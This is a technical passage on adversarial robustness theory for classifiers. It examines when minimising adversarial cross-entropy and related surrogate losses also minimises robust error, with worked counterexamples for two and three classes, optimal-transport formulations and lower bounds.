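Adversarial cross-entropy can also fail when every label has positive probability. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each have probability p at every input, and every other label has a smaller positive probability. Give each label the logarithm of its probability as its score, and add the small linear term s(w·x) to the score of "cat". As s goes to zero, the adversarial cross-entropy tends to its lowest possible value, the entropy of the label probabilities. The robust error is still 1, because the classifier never predicts the rare labels and the adversary can make it predict "dog" when the label is "cat" and "cat" when the label is "dog". The best robust error is 1 − p, which is 0.7 when p = 0.3. The construction requires a tie for the most probable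 label.

The same sequences show that every comp-sum loss with τ from 0 to 2, including the sum-exponential loss and mean absolute error, is adversarially inconsistent in general. Each loss is a convex, decreasing function of the true label's softmax probability (linear for mean absolute error), so when two labels are equally likely, splitting the probability evenly between them always achieves the lowest expected loss.

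### The published negative theorem

Awasthi and colleagues proved a general negative result in 2022 for supremum-based max, sum and constrained losses with two classes. Let Φ be convex and non-increasing. Suppose that H contains the all-zero classifier, and that at some input x a classifier in H keeps a positive margin for its predicted label over the whole ball. If a non-decreasing function f satisfies

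T(h) − T⋆ ≤ f( S(h) − S⋆ )

for every h in H and every distribution, then f is at least ½ everywhere.

With two classes, cross-entropy is the sum loss with Φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), which is convex and non-increasing, so the theorem covers it. Such a bound is useless in practice because even perfect training would guarantee only that the robust error is within 0.5 of its minimum.

A distribution that puts all the data at x, with both labels equally likely, shows why the theorem holds. By convexity, ½Φ(t) + ½Φ(−t) is at least Φ(0), so the all-zero classifier minimises the surrogate risk. The theorem counts ties as errors, so this classifier has a robust error of 1, whereas the classifier that keeps its margin over the ball has a robust error of ½. Hence f(0) ≥ ½, and f is non-decreasing.

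This argument uses the disputed rule for ties, but the conclusion hardly depends on that rule. If H contains linear classifiers with arbitrarily small slopes, the sequence on the shared ball implies f(t) ≥ ½ for every t > 0, however ties are handled. Linear models with bounded weights and a free choice of slope meet this condition, as do common network architectures.

Zhong's thesis also has a section on negative results for multiclass losses in the adversarial setting. According to the thesis introduction, the supremum-based sigmoid loss also has no useful bound with two classes, under mild assumptions on H. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t) is not convex, so nonconvexity alone does not guarantee a useful bound.

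### Which losses are consistent for every distribution

According to Zhong, the 2020 paper by Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed that, with two classes, convex surrogates are not calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues extended this result to supremum-based convex losses with generalised linear models and one-layer ReLU networks. Their simulations confirmed that calibrated surrogates can be inconsistent.

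The abstract of the 2021 paper makes the stronger claim that, without assumptions on the distribution, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent under attack. This claim cannot apply to all supremum-based losses over all measurable classifiers, because Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that some continuous losses of this kind are consistent.

Their theorem gives the exact condition. Let φ be a continuous, non-negative and non-increasing function of the margin that tends to zero for large margins. Its supremum-based version is consistent for every two-class distribution if and only if

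inf over t of [ ½φ(t) + ½φ(−t) ] < φ(0).

The left side is the lowest expected loss when both labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss of a classifier that favors neither. The condition therefore requires that favoring one label in this case gives a lower expected loss than favoring neither.

| Function φ(t) | φ(0) | Lowest expected loss at a coin flip | Consistent under attack? |
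|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(t − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The sigmoid loss is not adversarially consistent because, when the two labels are equally likely, its expected value is ½ for every score. Shifting the sigmoid to the right raises the loss at a score of zero without changing its limits at either end. Meunier and colleagues had proposed such shifted losses and proved them calibrated, but could not prove them consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem confirmed their conjecture that these losses are consistent.

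"Only if" follows from the shared-ball example. The proof of "if" replaces the adversary by a fixed attack:

1. A duality theorem states that the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the worst attacked version of the data. To make this version, the adversary moves each class's inputs by at most γ before seeing the classifier.
2. A sequence that minimises the adversarial surrogate risk must therefore also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. In addition, the fixed attack must be nearly the worst possible one against the classifiers late in the sequence.
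3. Under the condition, scores close to zero cost at least a fixed amount more than the best score, whatever the label probabilities. The scores on the attacked data therefore move out of some interval from −c to c, except on a vanishing fraction of the data.
4. Suppose the attacked copy of an input has the right label with a margin above c. If another point in the ball had a margin of zero or less, the loss there would be clearly higher than at the attacked copy, and the fixed attack would not be nearly the worst. So, with rare exceptions, the whole ball has the right label.

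The robust error thus approaches the ordinary error on the attacked data, which approaches the lowest possible robust error. The argument fails at the third step for cross-entropy because the scores can approach zero.

For comp-sum losses with two classes, the condition holds exactly when τ is above 2. At equal scores the loss is (1 − 2^(1−τ))/(τ − 1). Committing fully to one label gives a loss of 0 half the time and 1/(τ − 1) the other half, so the average is 1/(2(τ − 1)). This average is lower than the loss at equal scores only when τ is above 2. However, losses with τ above 2 are even flatter than mean absolute error on badly misclassified examples, and training with mean absolute error already worked poorly on CIFAR-100 without an adversary.

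### Which distributions cause the failure

The failure only requires labels to be ambiguous after the attack, so it can occur even when the original labels are not pure coin flips, which are rare in practice.

The example on the line from the first section, with cats at 0, dogs at 1.5 and γ = 1, shows that adversarial cross-entropy is not consistent in general. The input determines the label with certainty, but the adversary can move both classes to 0.75, where they are indistinguishable. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is again log 2, and the lowest robust error is ½. Suppose the margin of "cat" is s(0.75 − x) with s > 0. The adversary can push a cat to 1 and a dog to 0.5, which gives both labels a margin of −0.25s. The adversarial cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(0.25s)), which tends to log 2 as s shrinks to 0, but the robust error is 1 for every s > 0.

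Natalie Frank turned this idea into an exact criterion for two classes. A classifier can be described by the set A of inputs for which it predicts "cat", and it is optimal if its robust error is as low as possible. Optimal classifiers often differ in places that don't affect the robust error, so *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) introduces a looser kind of uniqueness. Two optimal sets A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal sets are equivalent in this sense.

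On the shared ball, "always cat" and "always dog" are both optimal. The regions they label "cat" are the whole space and the empty set, so the two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy only if every set is optimal. A half-space through the centre has robust error 1, so it is not optimal. The optimal classifier is therefore not unique up to degeneracy.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, for a distribution with a density, cross-entropy is consistent under attack if and only if the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The same holds for all other convex losses and, more generally, for any loss that fails the condition of Frank and Niles-Weed. An equivalent condition is that, after some optimal attack, the points where both labels are equally likely have probability zero.

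To illustrate the theorem, suppose cats and dogs are equally common and normally distributed on a line, with means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. Frank shows that with equal variances, the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when γ is less than half the distance between the means, which in this example means γ < 1.

With γ = 0.5, the best classifier predicts "cat" for positive inputs and has a robust error of 0.31. The optimal attack moves the means to 0.5 and −0.5. The labels are then equally likely only at 0, which has probability zero. Every sequence that minimises the adversarial cross-entropy then also minimises the robust error.

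On the same ordinary data, a perturbation size of γ = 1.5 lets the adversary make the two curves coincide, so an attacked input is equally likely to belong to either class. The best classifiers are now the two constant ones, with a robust error of ½. A linear classifier with margin s·x for "cat" approaches the lowest adversarial cross-entropy, log 2, as its slope s shrinks toward zero, but its robust error stays at 0.69.

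If both classes have mean zero and different variances, the optimal adversarial classifier is unique up to degeneracy for every radius γ. But Frank also gives a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive γ, however small, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. When zero robust error is achievable, cross-entropy is consistent even without a density.

The criterion is hard to check on real data. Frank's method for finding all the optimal classifiers works in one dimension. Finding a general method for higher dimensions is an open problem, and so is finding general conditions that ensure uniqueness. We therefore cannot use the theorem to tell whether adversarial cross-entropy is consistent for a distribution of photographs.

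No multiclass counterpart of Frank and Niles-Weed's condition or Frank's uniqueness theorem appears to have been published. The nearest result is in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025), which takes the lowest adversarial cross-entropy that any measurable classifier can achieve, with any number of classes, and rewrites it as a problem for the adversary. In this problem, the transport cost of moving the classes is zero for moves of up to γ and infinite beyond. A separate entropy-like penalty compares each moved class with one measure common to all of them, so the adversary gains by making the classes overlap. This reformulation is a multiclass relative of the duality that the two-class proofs rely on.

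They aim to compute lower bounds on the risk and do not ask whether approaching its minimum also minimises the robust error. They note that the best classifier for adversarial cross-entropy may not be unique, since the risk ignores the classifier's values at points more than γ from the data. They write that obtaining some form of uniqueness would require a more general notion, like the one Frank studied for two classes.

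## What changes when there are three or more classes?

The counterexamples so far relied on two labels with equal probability. With three classes, adversarial cross-entropy can be inconsistent even when all the classes have different frequencies. The best achievable robust error also starts to depend on whether a classifier must choose one label or may split probability among several.

### Hard and soft classifiers

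A hard classifier outputs one label for each input, while a soft classifier, such as a softmax network, outputs a probability for each label. The soft classifier's loss is one minus the probability of the true label. The soft robust error is the average loss under attack, when the true label's probability is taken at the point in the ball around the input where it is lowest. A hard classifier is a soft one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the lowest soft robust error is at most the lowest hard robust error.

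Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, point out that a soft classifier can be read as a randomised hard one that draws a label from its output probabilities. Its loss is the chance that the drawn label is wrong. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose a perturbation before the draw.

With two classes, randomising predictions does not lower the best achievable robust error. Suppose a soft classifier predicts "cat" at x with probability π(x) and "dog" otherwise. We can turn it into a hard classifier by drawing a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicting "cat" wherever π is above t. A cat is then safe from attack if t is below the lowest value of π in its ball, which happens with probability equal to that value. The same holds for dogs with 1 − π. The robust error of the hard classifier, averaged over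 thresholds, therefore equals that of the soft classifier, so at least one threshold does at least as well as the soft classifier. With three classes there is no single threshold to vary, so this argument does not apply.

### Three classes that overlap only in pairs

Let γ = 1, and let the inputs be points in the plane with the usual distance. Cats, dogs and foxes are each spread uniformly over a disc of radius 0.04, and the centres of the three discs form an equilateral triangle with side 1.9. Cats make up 40% of the data, dogs 35% and foxes 25%. The input determines the label.

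Two images from different classes are at most 1.9 + 0.08 = 1.98 apart, so their perturbation balls always overlap, but three balls from three different classes have no point common to all of them. This is because every point of the plane is at least 1.9/√3 ≈ 1.097 from some corner of the triangle, and so at least 1.057 from every image in the disc around that corner, which is more than the perturbation radius.

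For each cat, take the lowest probability that a classifier gives to "cat" in the ball around it, and let m₁ be the largest of these values over all cats. Define m₂ for dogs and m₃ for foxes in the same way. Every cat's ball shares a point with every dog's ball, and the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" there add up to at most one. Hence

m₁ + m₂ ≤ 1, m₁ + m₃ ≤ 1, m₂ + m₃ ≤ 1.

For a hard classifier, each of these numbers is 0 or 1, so at most one of them is 1. At best, it classifies every cat correctly under attack and gets everything else wrong. The lowest hard robust error is therefore 0.60, and the classifier that always predicts "cat" attains it.

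The accuracy of a soft classifier is at most

0.40 m₁ + 0.35 m₂ + 0.25 m₃ = 0.25 (m₁ + m₂) + 0.15 (m₁ + m₃) + 0.10 (m₂ + m₃) ≤ 0.50.

A soft classifier can reach 0.50 by giving probability ½ to each of the two labels within reach in every overlap, and probability 1 to the only label within reach elsewhere, so the lowest soft robust error is 0.50.

Randomizing helps because the adversary has to move before it sees the result of the draw. Suppose a hard classifier predicts "cat" where cats and dogs overlap, "dog" where dogs and foxes overlap, and "fox" where foxes and cats overlap. Each class loses in one of its two overlaps, and the adversary can move every input there, so the robust error is 1. The classifier that predicts the other class in each overlap also has a robust error of 1. But if we toss a coin to choose between the two classifiers after the adversary has moved, the adversary has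 to guess which overlap to use and is wrong half the time, so the error falls to 0.50.

For other weights, the best soft accuracy is the larger of ½ and the largest weight, so hedging helps exactly when every class has less than half of the data. Dai and colleagues derive the formula for the best accuracy for three examples that conflict only in pairs. They print it as the lowest loss, but their linear program shows that it is the highest accuracy.

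### Cross-entropy forces a tie

Now train with adversarial cross-entropy. The loss of each cat is at least −log m₁, and similarly for the other classes, so the risk is at least

−0.40 log m₁ − 0.35 log m₂ − 0.25 log m₃ = −0.25 log(m₁m₂) − 0.15 log(m₁m₃) − 0.10 log(m₂m₃).

Two non-negative numbers whose sum is at most one have a product of at most ¼. The risk is therefore at least 0.50 · log 4 = log 2, with equality only if all three numbers are ½. The coefficient of each pair is ½ minus the weight of the remaining class, so the same argument gives a lower bound of log 2 for any weights if none exceeds ½.

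If the cats are guaranteed ½ and the dogs are guaranteed ½, both labels must have probability exactly ½ wherever the two classes overlap. At the optimum, the labels therefore tie in every overlap, even though no two classes are equally common. Close to the optimum, either label can be ahead by an arbitrarily small margin.

For each overlap, the table gives the lead of the higher-scoring label over the other label within reach. The label not within reach scores 10 below the lower of those two. Where only one class is within reach, its label leads comfortably. Continuous functions can have these scores because the overlaps are separate regions.

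| Classifier | Adversarial cross-entropy | Hard robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, lead 0.01 | 0.6982 | 1 |
| Cyclic preferences, lead 0.001 | 0.6937 | 1 |
| "Cat" leads in both its overlaps, lead 0.01 | 0.6942 | 0.60 |
| "Fox" leads in both its overlaps, lead 0.01 | 0.6957 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 everywhere | 1.0805 | 0.60 |
| Lowest possible | 0.6931 | 0.60 |

The cyclic classifier's cross-entropy can be as close to the minimum as we like, yet an adversary can defeat it on every input. The constant classifier has the lowest possible robust error, but its cross-entropy is more than 50% above the minimum. The other comp-sum losses with τ from 0 to 2 have the same problem. They are convex in the probability of the true label, so the same weighting of the pairs shows that all three guaranteed probabilities must again be ½.

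Without the foxes, the failure disappears. Cats would then make up 53.3% of the data and dogs 46.7%, and the lowest cross-entropy, 0.691, requires m₁ = 0.533 and m₂ = 0.467. Any classifier with cross-entropy close enough to this minimum gives "cat" a probability above ½ wherever a cat can be moved, so its robust error is 0.467, the lowest possible. Unequal weights are enough to break the tie between two classes that overlap completely, but with three classes that overlap in pairs, one class must make up more than half the data. If the weights were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the optimum would give "cat" a probability of at least 0.60 wherever a cat can be moved, and the robust error would again be the lowest possible.

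The cyclic classifier in this example would do better if the label were drawn at random from its softmax probabilities. With a lead of 0.01, its soft robust error is about 0.5025, lower than that of any hard classifier. But random draws don't always help. Suppose two classes overlap completely and have weights 0.60 and 0.40. The cross-entropy optimum guarantees the true label a probability of 0.60 for the larger class and 0.40 for the smaller. A random draw then has an error of 0.48, while always predicting the larger class has an error of 0.40.

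### A larger radius removes the ties but not the failure

If γ increases to 1.2 with the same data, the adversary can move every image to the centre of the triangle, which is at most 1.097 + 0.04 = 1.137 away. The three probabilities at the centre add up to one, so m₁ + m₂ + m₃ ≤ 1. The best soft accuracy falls to 0.40, and hard and soft classifiers have the same lowest robust error, 0.60.

The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is now 1.0805, the entropy of the class frequencies. A classifier reaches it only if its guaranteed probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so "cat" clearly has the highest probability at the centre. The constant classifier with these probabilities reaches the minimum and also has the lowest robust error.

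Another classifier attains the same minimum. Near the midpoint between the cats and the dogs, which no fox can reach, it assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01 to "cat", "dog" and "fox". Elsewhere it keeps the constant probabilities. The worst-case loss of the cats does not change, because their lowest probability is still 0.40. The dogs still have their lowest probability, 0.35, at the centre, and the foxes cannot reach the altered region. But the robust error is 1, because the adversary can move every cat to the altered region, where the classifier predicts "dog", and every dog and fox to the centre, where it predicts "cat".

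This classifier has finite scores and minimises the risk exactly, and its mistakes are not near-ties, since the probability of "dog" exceeds that of "cat" by 0.19. On the two-class shared ball, the exact minimiser was harmless once a fixed rule resolved ties. With three classes, a label can have a guaranteed probability below ½ and still be the best choice. The remaining probability may be spread over the other labels or concentrated on one of them. Adversarial cross-entropy does not distinguish these cases, because it depends only on how low the probability of the true label can fall.

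### The two-class criterion does not carry over

According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, cross-entropy is consistent for a two-class distribution with a density exactly when the optimal hard classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The three discs also have a density, and their optimal hard classifier is unique up to degeneracy at both radii. To reach the optimal robust error of 0.60, a classifier must predict "cat" at every point a cat can be moved to. Its predictions elsewhere don't affect the error, because every dog and every fox can be moved to a point where the prediction is "cat". If the criterion held unchanged for three classes, cross-entropy would be consistent here, but it is not.

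The equivalent two-class condition, that some optimal attack leaves no probability on ties, does not carry over to three or more classes either. At γ = 1, an optimal attack puts all the data on ties, so the condition gives the right answer. At γ = 1.2, moving all the data to the centre is an optimal attack and leaves no ties, but cross-entropy fails.

### The best soft classifier on a finite dataset

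Dai and colleagues extend the reasoning about m₁, m₂ and m₃ to any finite list of examples. They join a group of examples from different classes whenever their perturbation balls all share a point, and call the result a conflict hypergraph. For each example v, let q(v) be the lowest probability that a soft classifier gives v's true label within v's ball. They prove that a soft classifier can achieve a list of non-negative numbers q(v) if and only if the numbers in every joined group add up to at most one. The lowest soft robust error is then one minus the largest average of q(v) under these constraints, which can be found with a linear program.

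For hard classifiers, each q(v) must be 0 or 1, so the task is to find the heaviest set of examples in which no two conflict. With two classes, every conflict is between a cat and a dog. For graphs of this kind, the linear program always has an optimal solution in which every q(v) is 0 or 1, so the best hard classifier does as well as the best soft one and can be found efficiently. With three or more classes, the best solution may contain fractions such as ½, ½, ½, and finding the best hard classifier is NP-hard in general.

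Dai and colleagues also measured how much conflicts among three or more classes matter on images, for an adversary that can move each image within a fixed Euclidean radius. With three classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images per class, three-way conflicts changed the lowest achievable error only once that error was above 0.4. With all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a radius of 3, they found 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts, none of which changed their lower bound on the error.

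These counts don't show whether hard and soft classifiers differ, because the gap arises when three examples conflict in pairs but not as a triple. Dai and colleagues therefore computed an upper bound on the lowest error a hard classifier can achieve. At small radii it nearly matched the lower bound for soft classifiers, so they expect little difference between hard and soft classifiers at the radii used in practice. The upper bound rose sharply from a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so whether the two differ at these larger radii remains unknown.

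The calculation treats the training images as the whole distribution. Unseen images fill some of the space between them, so the true classes may overlap at smaller radii. Overlap is not the main obstacle for current networks, though. On three CIFAR-10 classes, a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an error of about 0.6 at a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

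### The optimum as a transport problem

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, treat general distributions, including continuous ones. Let μᵢ be the distribution of class i, scaled so that its total mass is the frequency of the class. For a fixed radius, one minus the lowest soft robust error equals the value of

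maximise Σ ∫ gᵢ dμᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ 1 over every group of classes and every choice of one example xᵢ from each whose balls share a point.

This is the linear program again, with gᵢ(x) as the guaranteed probability of the true label at x. It describes the task of the learner. The adversary has a matching task, which the paper calls a generalised barycentre problem:

minimise λ(𝒳), subject to λ ≥ μ̃ᵢ for every class i.

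Here μ̃ᵢ is class i after the adversary has moved its mass by at most γ, λ is a measure that is at least as large as every μ̃ᵢ everywhere, and λ(𝒳) is its total mass. The smallest such λ has, at each location, the mass of the most common class there. Its total mass is therefore the share of the data that the best classifier gets right once the attack is fixed. The adversary tries to reduce this share by making the classes overlap.

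On the three discs with γ = 1, an optimal attack splits the classes as follows:

| Overlap | Cats | Dogs | Foxes | Mass of the cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cats and foxes | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dogs and foxes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The cover has a mass of 0.50, which matches the best soft accuracy. The masses are also the coefficients in the proof of the bound.

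García Trillos and colleagues also show that the adversary's task splits into small ones. An optimal attack brings together groups of at most K examples, where K is the number of classes, and only the choice of groups has to be solved globally. That choice is a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which matches several distributions at once instead of two. Even where the adversary can group all K classes, doing so is not always best. The researchers warn that general-purpose solvers can become too slow beyond about four classes.

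A solution of the transport problem and its dual yields a soft classifier and an attack that form a saddle point, meaning that neither can be improved while the other stays fixed. The published formula for the classifier could produce negative probabilities, and a later version of the paper corrects it.

Hard classifiers need not have a saddle point. Against the fixed attack in the table, a hard classifier that always picks one of the two labels present is wrong on exactly half of the data. An adversary who responds to that classifier raises its error to at least 0.60. Frank and Niles-Weed's two-class consistency proof replaces the adversary with a fixed attack and relies on the lowest ordinary error on the attacked data being equal to the lowest robust error. On the three discs these values are 0.50 and 0.60, so the proof does not extend directly to more classes.

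### The same problem for cross-entropy

García Trillos and García Trillos extended this theory from the zero-one loss to other losses in 2025. For cross-entropy and a fixed radius, the constraints stay the same and a logarithm enters the objective. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is the value of

minimise −Σ ∫ log ψᵢ dμᵢ, subject to Σ ψᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ 1 over the same groups as before.

The calculation for the three discs is a special case, with ψ = ½ for every image when γ = 1. The theorem also covers the losses (1 − π^(1−α))/(1 − α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, where π is the probability of the true label. These are the comp-sum losses with τ = 2 − α. At α = 0 the loss is 1 − π, so the lowest soft robust error equals the lowest adversarial mean absolute error.

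A solution of this problem also gives an optimal classifier. In general, a cost function c(x, z) penalizes the adversary for moving x to z. Let φᵢ be the optimal potentials, which equal log ψᵢ when the radius is fixed. The transformed potential of label i at a point z is the smallest value of c(x, z) − φᵢ(x) over the examples x of class i. The optimal classifier is the softmax of the negatives of these transformed potentials.

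For a fixed radius the cost is either zero or infinite, so the formula is easy to apply. Its value for a label at z is the largest ψ among the examples of that class within distance γ, or zero if there are none, divided by the sum of these maxima over the labels. On the discs with γ = 1, this gives ½ and ½ in every overlap. With γ = 1.2, it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at the centre, and 0.53 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog" where only those two classes are within reach. "Cat" then has the largest value wherever this is needed, and the robust error is 0.60. The formula selects a good minimiser at the larger radius, but the minimiser with a robust error of 1 has the same cross-entropy risk, so minimising that risk does not favour either one.

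The adversary's version replaces the requirement that λ cover every moved class by a penalty. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy equals

1 − min { λ(𝒳) + Σ KL(μ̃ᵢ | λ) },

where the minimum is over λ and over all attacks within the radius. KL(μ̃ᵢ | λ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the integral of the logarithm of the density of μ̃ᵢ relative to λ, weighted by μ̃ᵢ.

For a fixed attack, we can find the best λ by hand. If the moved classes have densities uᵢ at some location and λ has density ℓ, that location contributes ℓ + Σ uᵢ log(uᵢ/ℓ), which is smallest when ℓ = Σ uᵢ. So the best λ is the sum of the moved classes and has mass one. This leaves the average of −log(uᵢ/ℓ), where uᵢ/ℓ is the probability of the true label i given the attacked input. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is therefore the largest average label entropy that an attack can produce.

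At γ = 1, the attack in the table leaves two equally likely labels at every perturbed input, so the entropy is log 2. At γ = 1.2, moving every input to the centre gives the entropy of the class frequencies, 1.0805. Under the zero-one loss, only the frequency of the most common label at each location matters to the adversary, while under cross-entropy it also gains from making the other labels more evenly distributed.

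### Computing lower bounds

The value of either problem is a lower bound on the loss any network can achieve on the same data. A bound for the zero-one loss also holds for cross-entropy, because −log π is never less than 1 − π, but it is usually looser than the cross-entropy bound. At γ = 1 on the three discs, the zero-one bound is 0.50 and the cross-entropy bound is 0.69.

García Trillos and García Trillos first computed the bounds for 60 points in the plane, 20 from each of three normal distributions with unit variance. As the radius grew, the lowest cross-entropy rose towards log 3 ≈ 1.10, the value for complete confusion among three equally common classes. At a radius of 1, the optimal classifiers for the zero-one loss and cross-entropy differed by more than 0.1 in probability only near the boundaries between the groups, where cross-entropy tended to give more weight to a point's own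 label.

They then used 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. To save time, they considered only groups of at most two or at most three classes. Dropping constraints can only lower the bound, so the result remains valid. Allowing three classes instead of two made little difference at small radii. When they limited the largest change to any pixel, their solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large radii. The experiment shows that the method works on images, but a bound for 200 images can be far below the lowest risk for the full distribution of digits.

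Such a bound can show how far a network's adversarial cross-entropy is from the optimum on the data used. But it cannot certify the robust error, because the cyclic classifier on the discs comes within 0.001 of the bound and still fails on every input.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, recall that an optimal soft classifier and an optimal attack for the zero-one loss exist under mild conditions, which allow a fixed radius. But cross-entropy optima are not always unique. The two minimisers at γ = 1.2 differ even at points that the adversary can reach.

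Kim and Kwon also give an example in which a tiny change in the data halves the lowest soft robust error. They measure distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, and set γ = 1. Three equally common classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Any two of these points are exactly 2 apart, and all three balls meet at the origin. The adversary moves everything there, so the lowest error is 2/3. If the third point shifts left by 1/n, its ball no longer touches the others, so a classifier can always recognise the third class and the lowest error drops to 1/3. This happens for every n, so the lowest error does not converge to its value for the original data as n grows.

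They conclude that the optimal classifiers do not converge either. An optimal classifier for the shifted data gives the third label a probability of zero at the origin, whereas they claim that an optimal classifier for the original data must give each label 1/3 there. That claim is wrong, because always predicting the first label also achieves the lowest error on the original data, 2/3. Every classifier that is optimal for the shifted data is also optimal for the original data, because the probabilities it guarantees for the first two classes add up to one, which is enough for an accuracy of 1/3. The real difficulty is that a classifier that is optimal for the original data, such as the constant one, can have twice the lowest possible error after an arbitrarily small shift.

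The jump comes from the sharp limit on the adversary, who can move an input by up to γ without penalty, but no further. Kim and Kwon therefore study smoother cost functions, such as (distance/γ)^p with p > 1, which approach the sharp limit as p grows. With these, if a sequence of datasets converges to a distribution, some subsequence of the optimal classifiers and attacks converges to an optimal pair for that distribution. If each class also has a density and a connected support, the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes. Kim and Kwon prove that the optimal classifier is unique only for two classes, and only outside a degenerate case. These results concern the soft zero-one loss, so they do not show that cross-entropy becomes consistent when the cost function is smooth.

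The shape of the optimal decision regions is also better understood for two classes. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, under regularity conditions on the data, the optimal robust region for a class differs from the ordinary optimal region by a distance of at most order √γ, or order γ if the ordinary boundary is smooth. They hope their estimate will help with more classes, where the analysis has to deal with junctions where several regions meet.

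## When does adversarial cross-entropy still carry a guarantee?

In all the worked counterexamples so far, the lowest adversarial cross-entropy was at least log 2, or about 0.693. A classifier with a loss below log 2 must classify some examples correctly under attack. If the loss can go to zero, minimising it also minimises the robust error.

### Dividing the loss by log 2

A successful attack leaves the true label with a softmax probability of at most ½, and so with a loss of at least log 2. This is the source of the inequality from the first section,

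T(h) ≤ S(h) / log 2 ≈ 1.44 S(h),

where T is the robust error and S the adversarial cross-entropy. The inequality holds for every classifier, every distribution and any number of classes, whether or not ties count as errors.

| Adversarial cross-entropy | Robust error is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.072 |
| 0.10 | 0.144 |
| 0.35 | 0.505 |
| 0.69 | 0.995 |
| 0.693 or more | no information |

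The factor 1/log 2 cannot be smaller, because the two sides of the inequality are almost equal when two labels tie on some inputs and the classifier is right with near certainty on the rest. Other comp-sum losses satisfy the same inequality with log 2 replaced by the loss's value at a probability of ½. The factor is 1 for the sum-exponential loss and 2 for mean absolute error.

If the worst-case loss of each example is known, the share of examples where it is at least log 2 is an upper bound on the robust error. Every other example is classified correctly throughout the ball, because its true label keeps a probability above ½. This bound is never larger than S(h)/log 2, the bound from the average loss. With more than two classes, it can still overestimate the robust error, since a label can have the highest score with a probability below ½.

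### When a perfectly robust classifier exists

The inequality compares the robust error with the loss itself. Consistency is about the excess loss, so the two match up only if the lowest loss is zero. This is the case under three conditions:

- some classifier h in H has zero robust error;
- its scores are continuous functions of the input;
- H is closed under scaling, meaning that it also contains c·h for every c > 0.

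To see why, take an example (x, y) on which h is robust. The margin of y is positive at every point of the ball. Because the scores are continuous and the ball is closed and bounded, the margin has a smallest value m on it, and m is also positive. Multiplying all scores by c raises this smallest margin to cm. With n classes, the worst-case loss is then at most

log( 1 + (n − 1) e^(−cm) ),

which tends to zero as c grows. The value of m differs between examples and may be tiny for some of them, but the loss never exceeds log n on any, so the average tends to zero as well (by dominated convergence). Hence S⋆ = 0. If S(hₙ) → S⋆ for any sequence in H, then T(hₙ) ≤ S(hₙ)/log 2 → 0.

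The proof doesn't use symmetry or completeness of H, or any form of calibration. It also gives a linear rate, whereas the general bound for ordinary cross-entropy has a square root. Common networks meet the two conditions on H because they compute continuous functions and rescaling the last layer multiplies all scores by a constant. Continuity matters because a discontinuous classifier's margin can be positive throughout a ball but come arbitrarily close to zero, in which case scaling the scores does not bring the worst-case loss below log 2.

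Real data may only come close to this ideal, and the guarantee then weakens quickly. Suppose training can reach any measurable function and some classifier has a robust error of ε. Give its predicted label a probability of 1 − ε and share the rest equally among the other labels. The adversarial cross-entropy is then at most

−(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε log( ε/(n − 1) ),

so S⋆ is no larger than this, and dividing by log 2 limits the robust error that perfect training can end with. For ten classes, the limit is 1.5% if ε is 0.1%, 11% if ε is 1%, and 79% if ε is 10%.

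The actual robust error may be much lower than these limits, but some excess error is unavoidable in the worst case. If 98% of the data is easy to classify robustly and the other 2% lies on the two-class shared ball, the best robust error is 1%, but a sequence of classifiers that minimises adversarial cross-entropy can stay at 2%.

### Limits on the size of the scores

Without closure under scaling, the guarantee can fail even though a perfectly robust classifier is available. Take two classes and linear scores w·x, with "positive" as the prediction when the score is above zero, and require w to have length 1. Let γ = 0.1 in the usual distance. The data consist of two positive examples, (1, 0) with weight 0.95 and (−0.5, 0.8) with weight 0.05. There is no bias term, so the model cannot simply call everything positive. (Adding the mirror images of both points as negative examples would leave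 all the figures below unchanged.)

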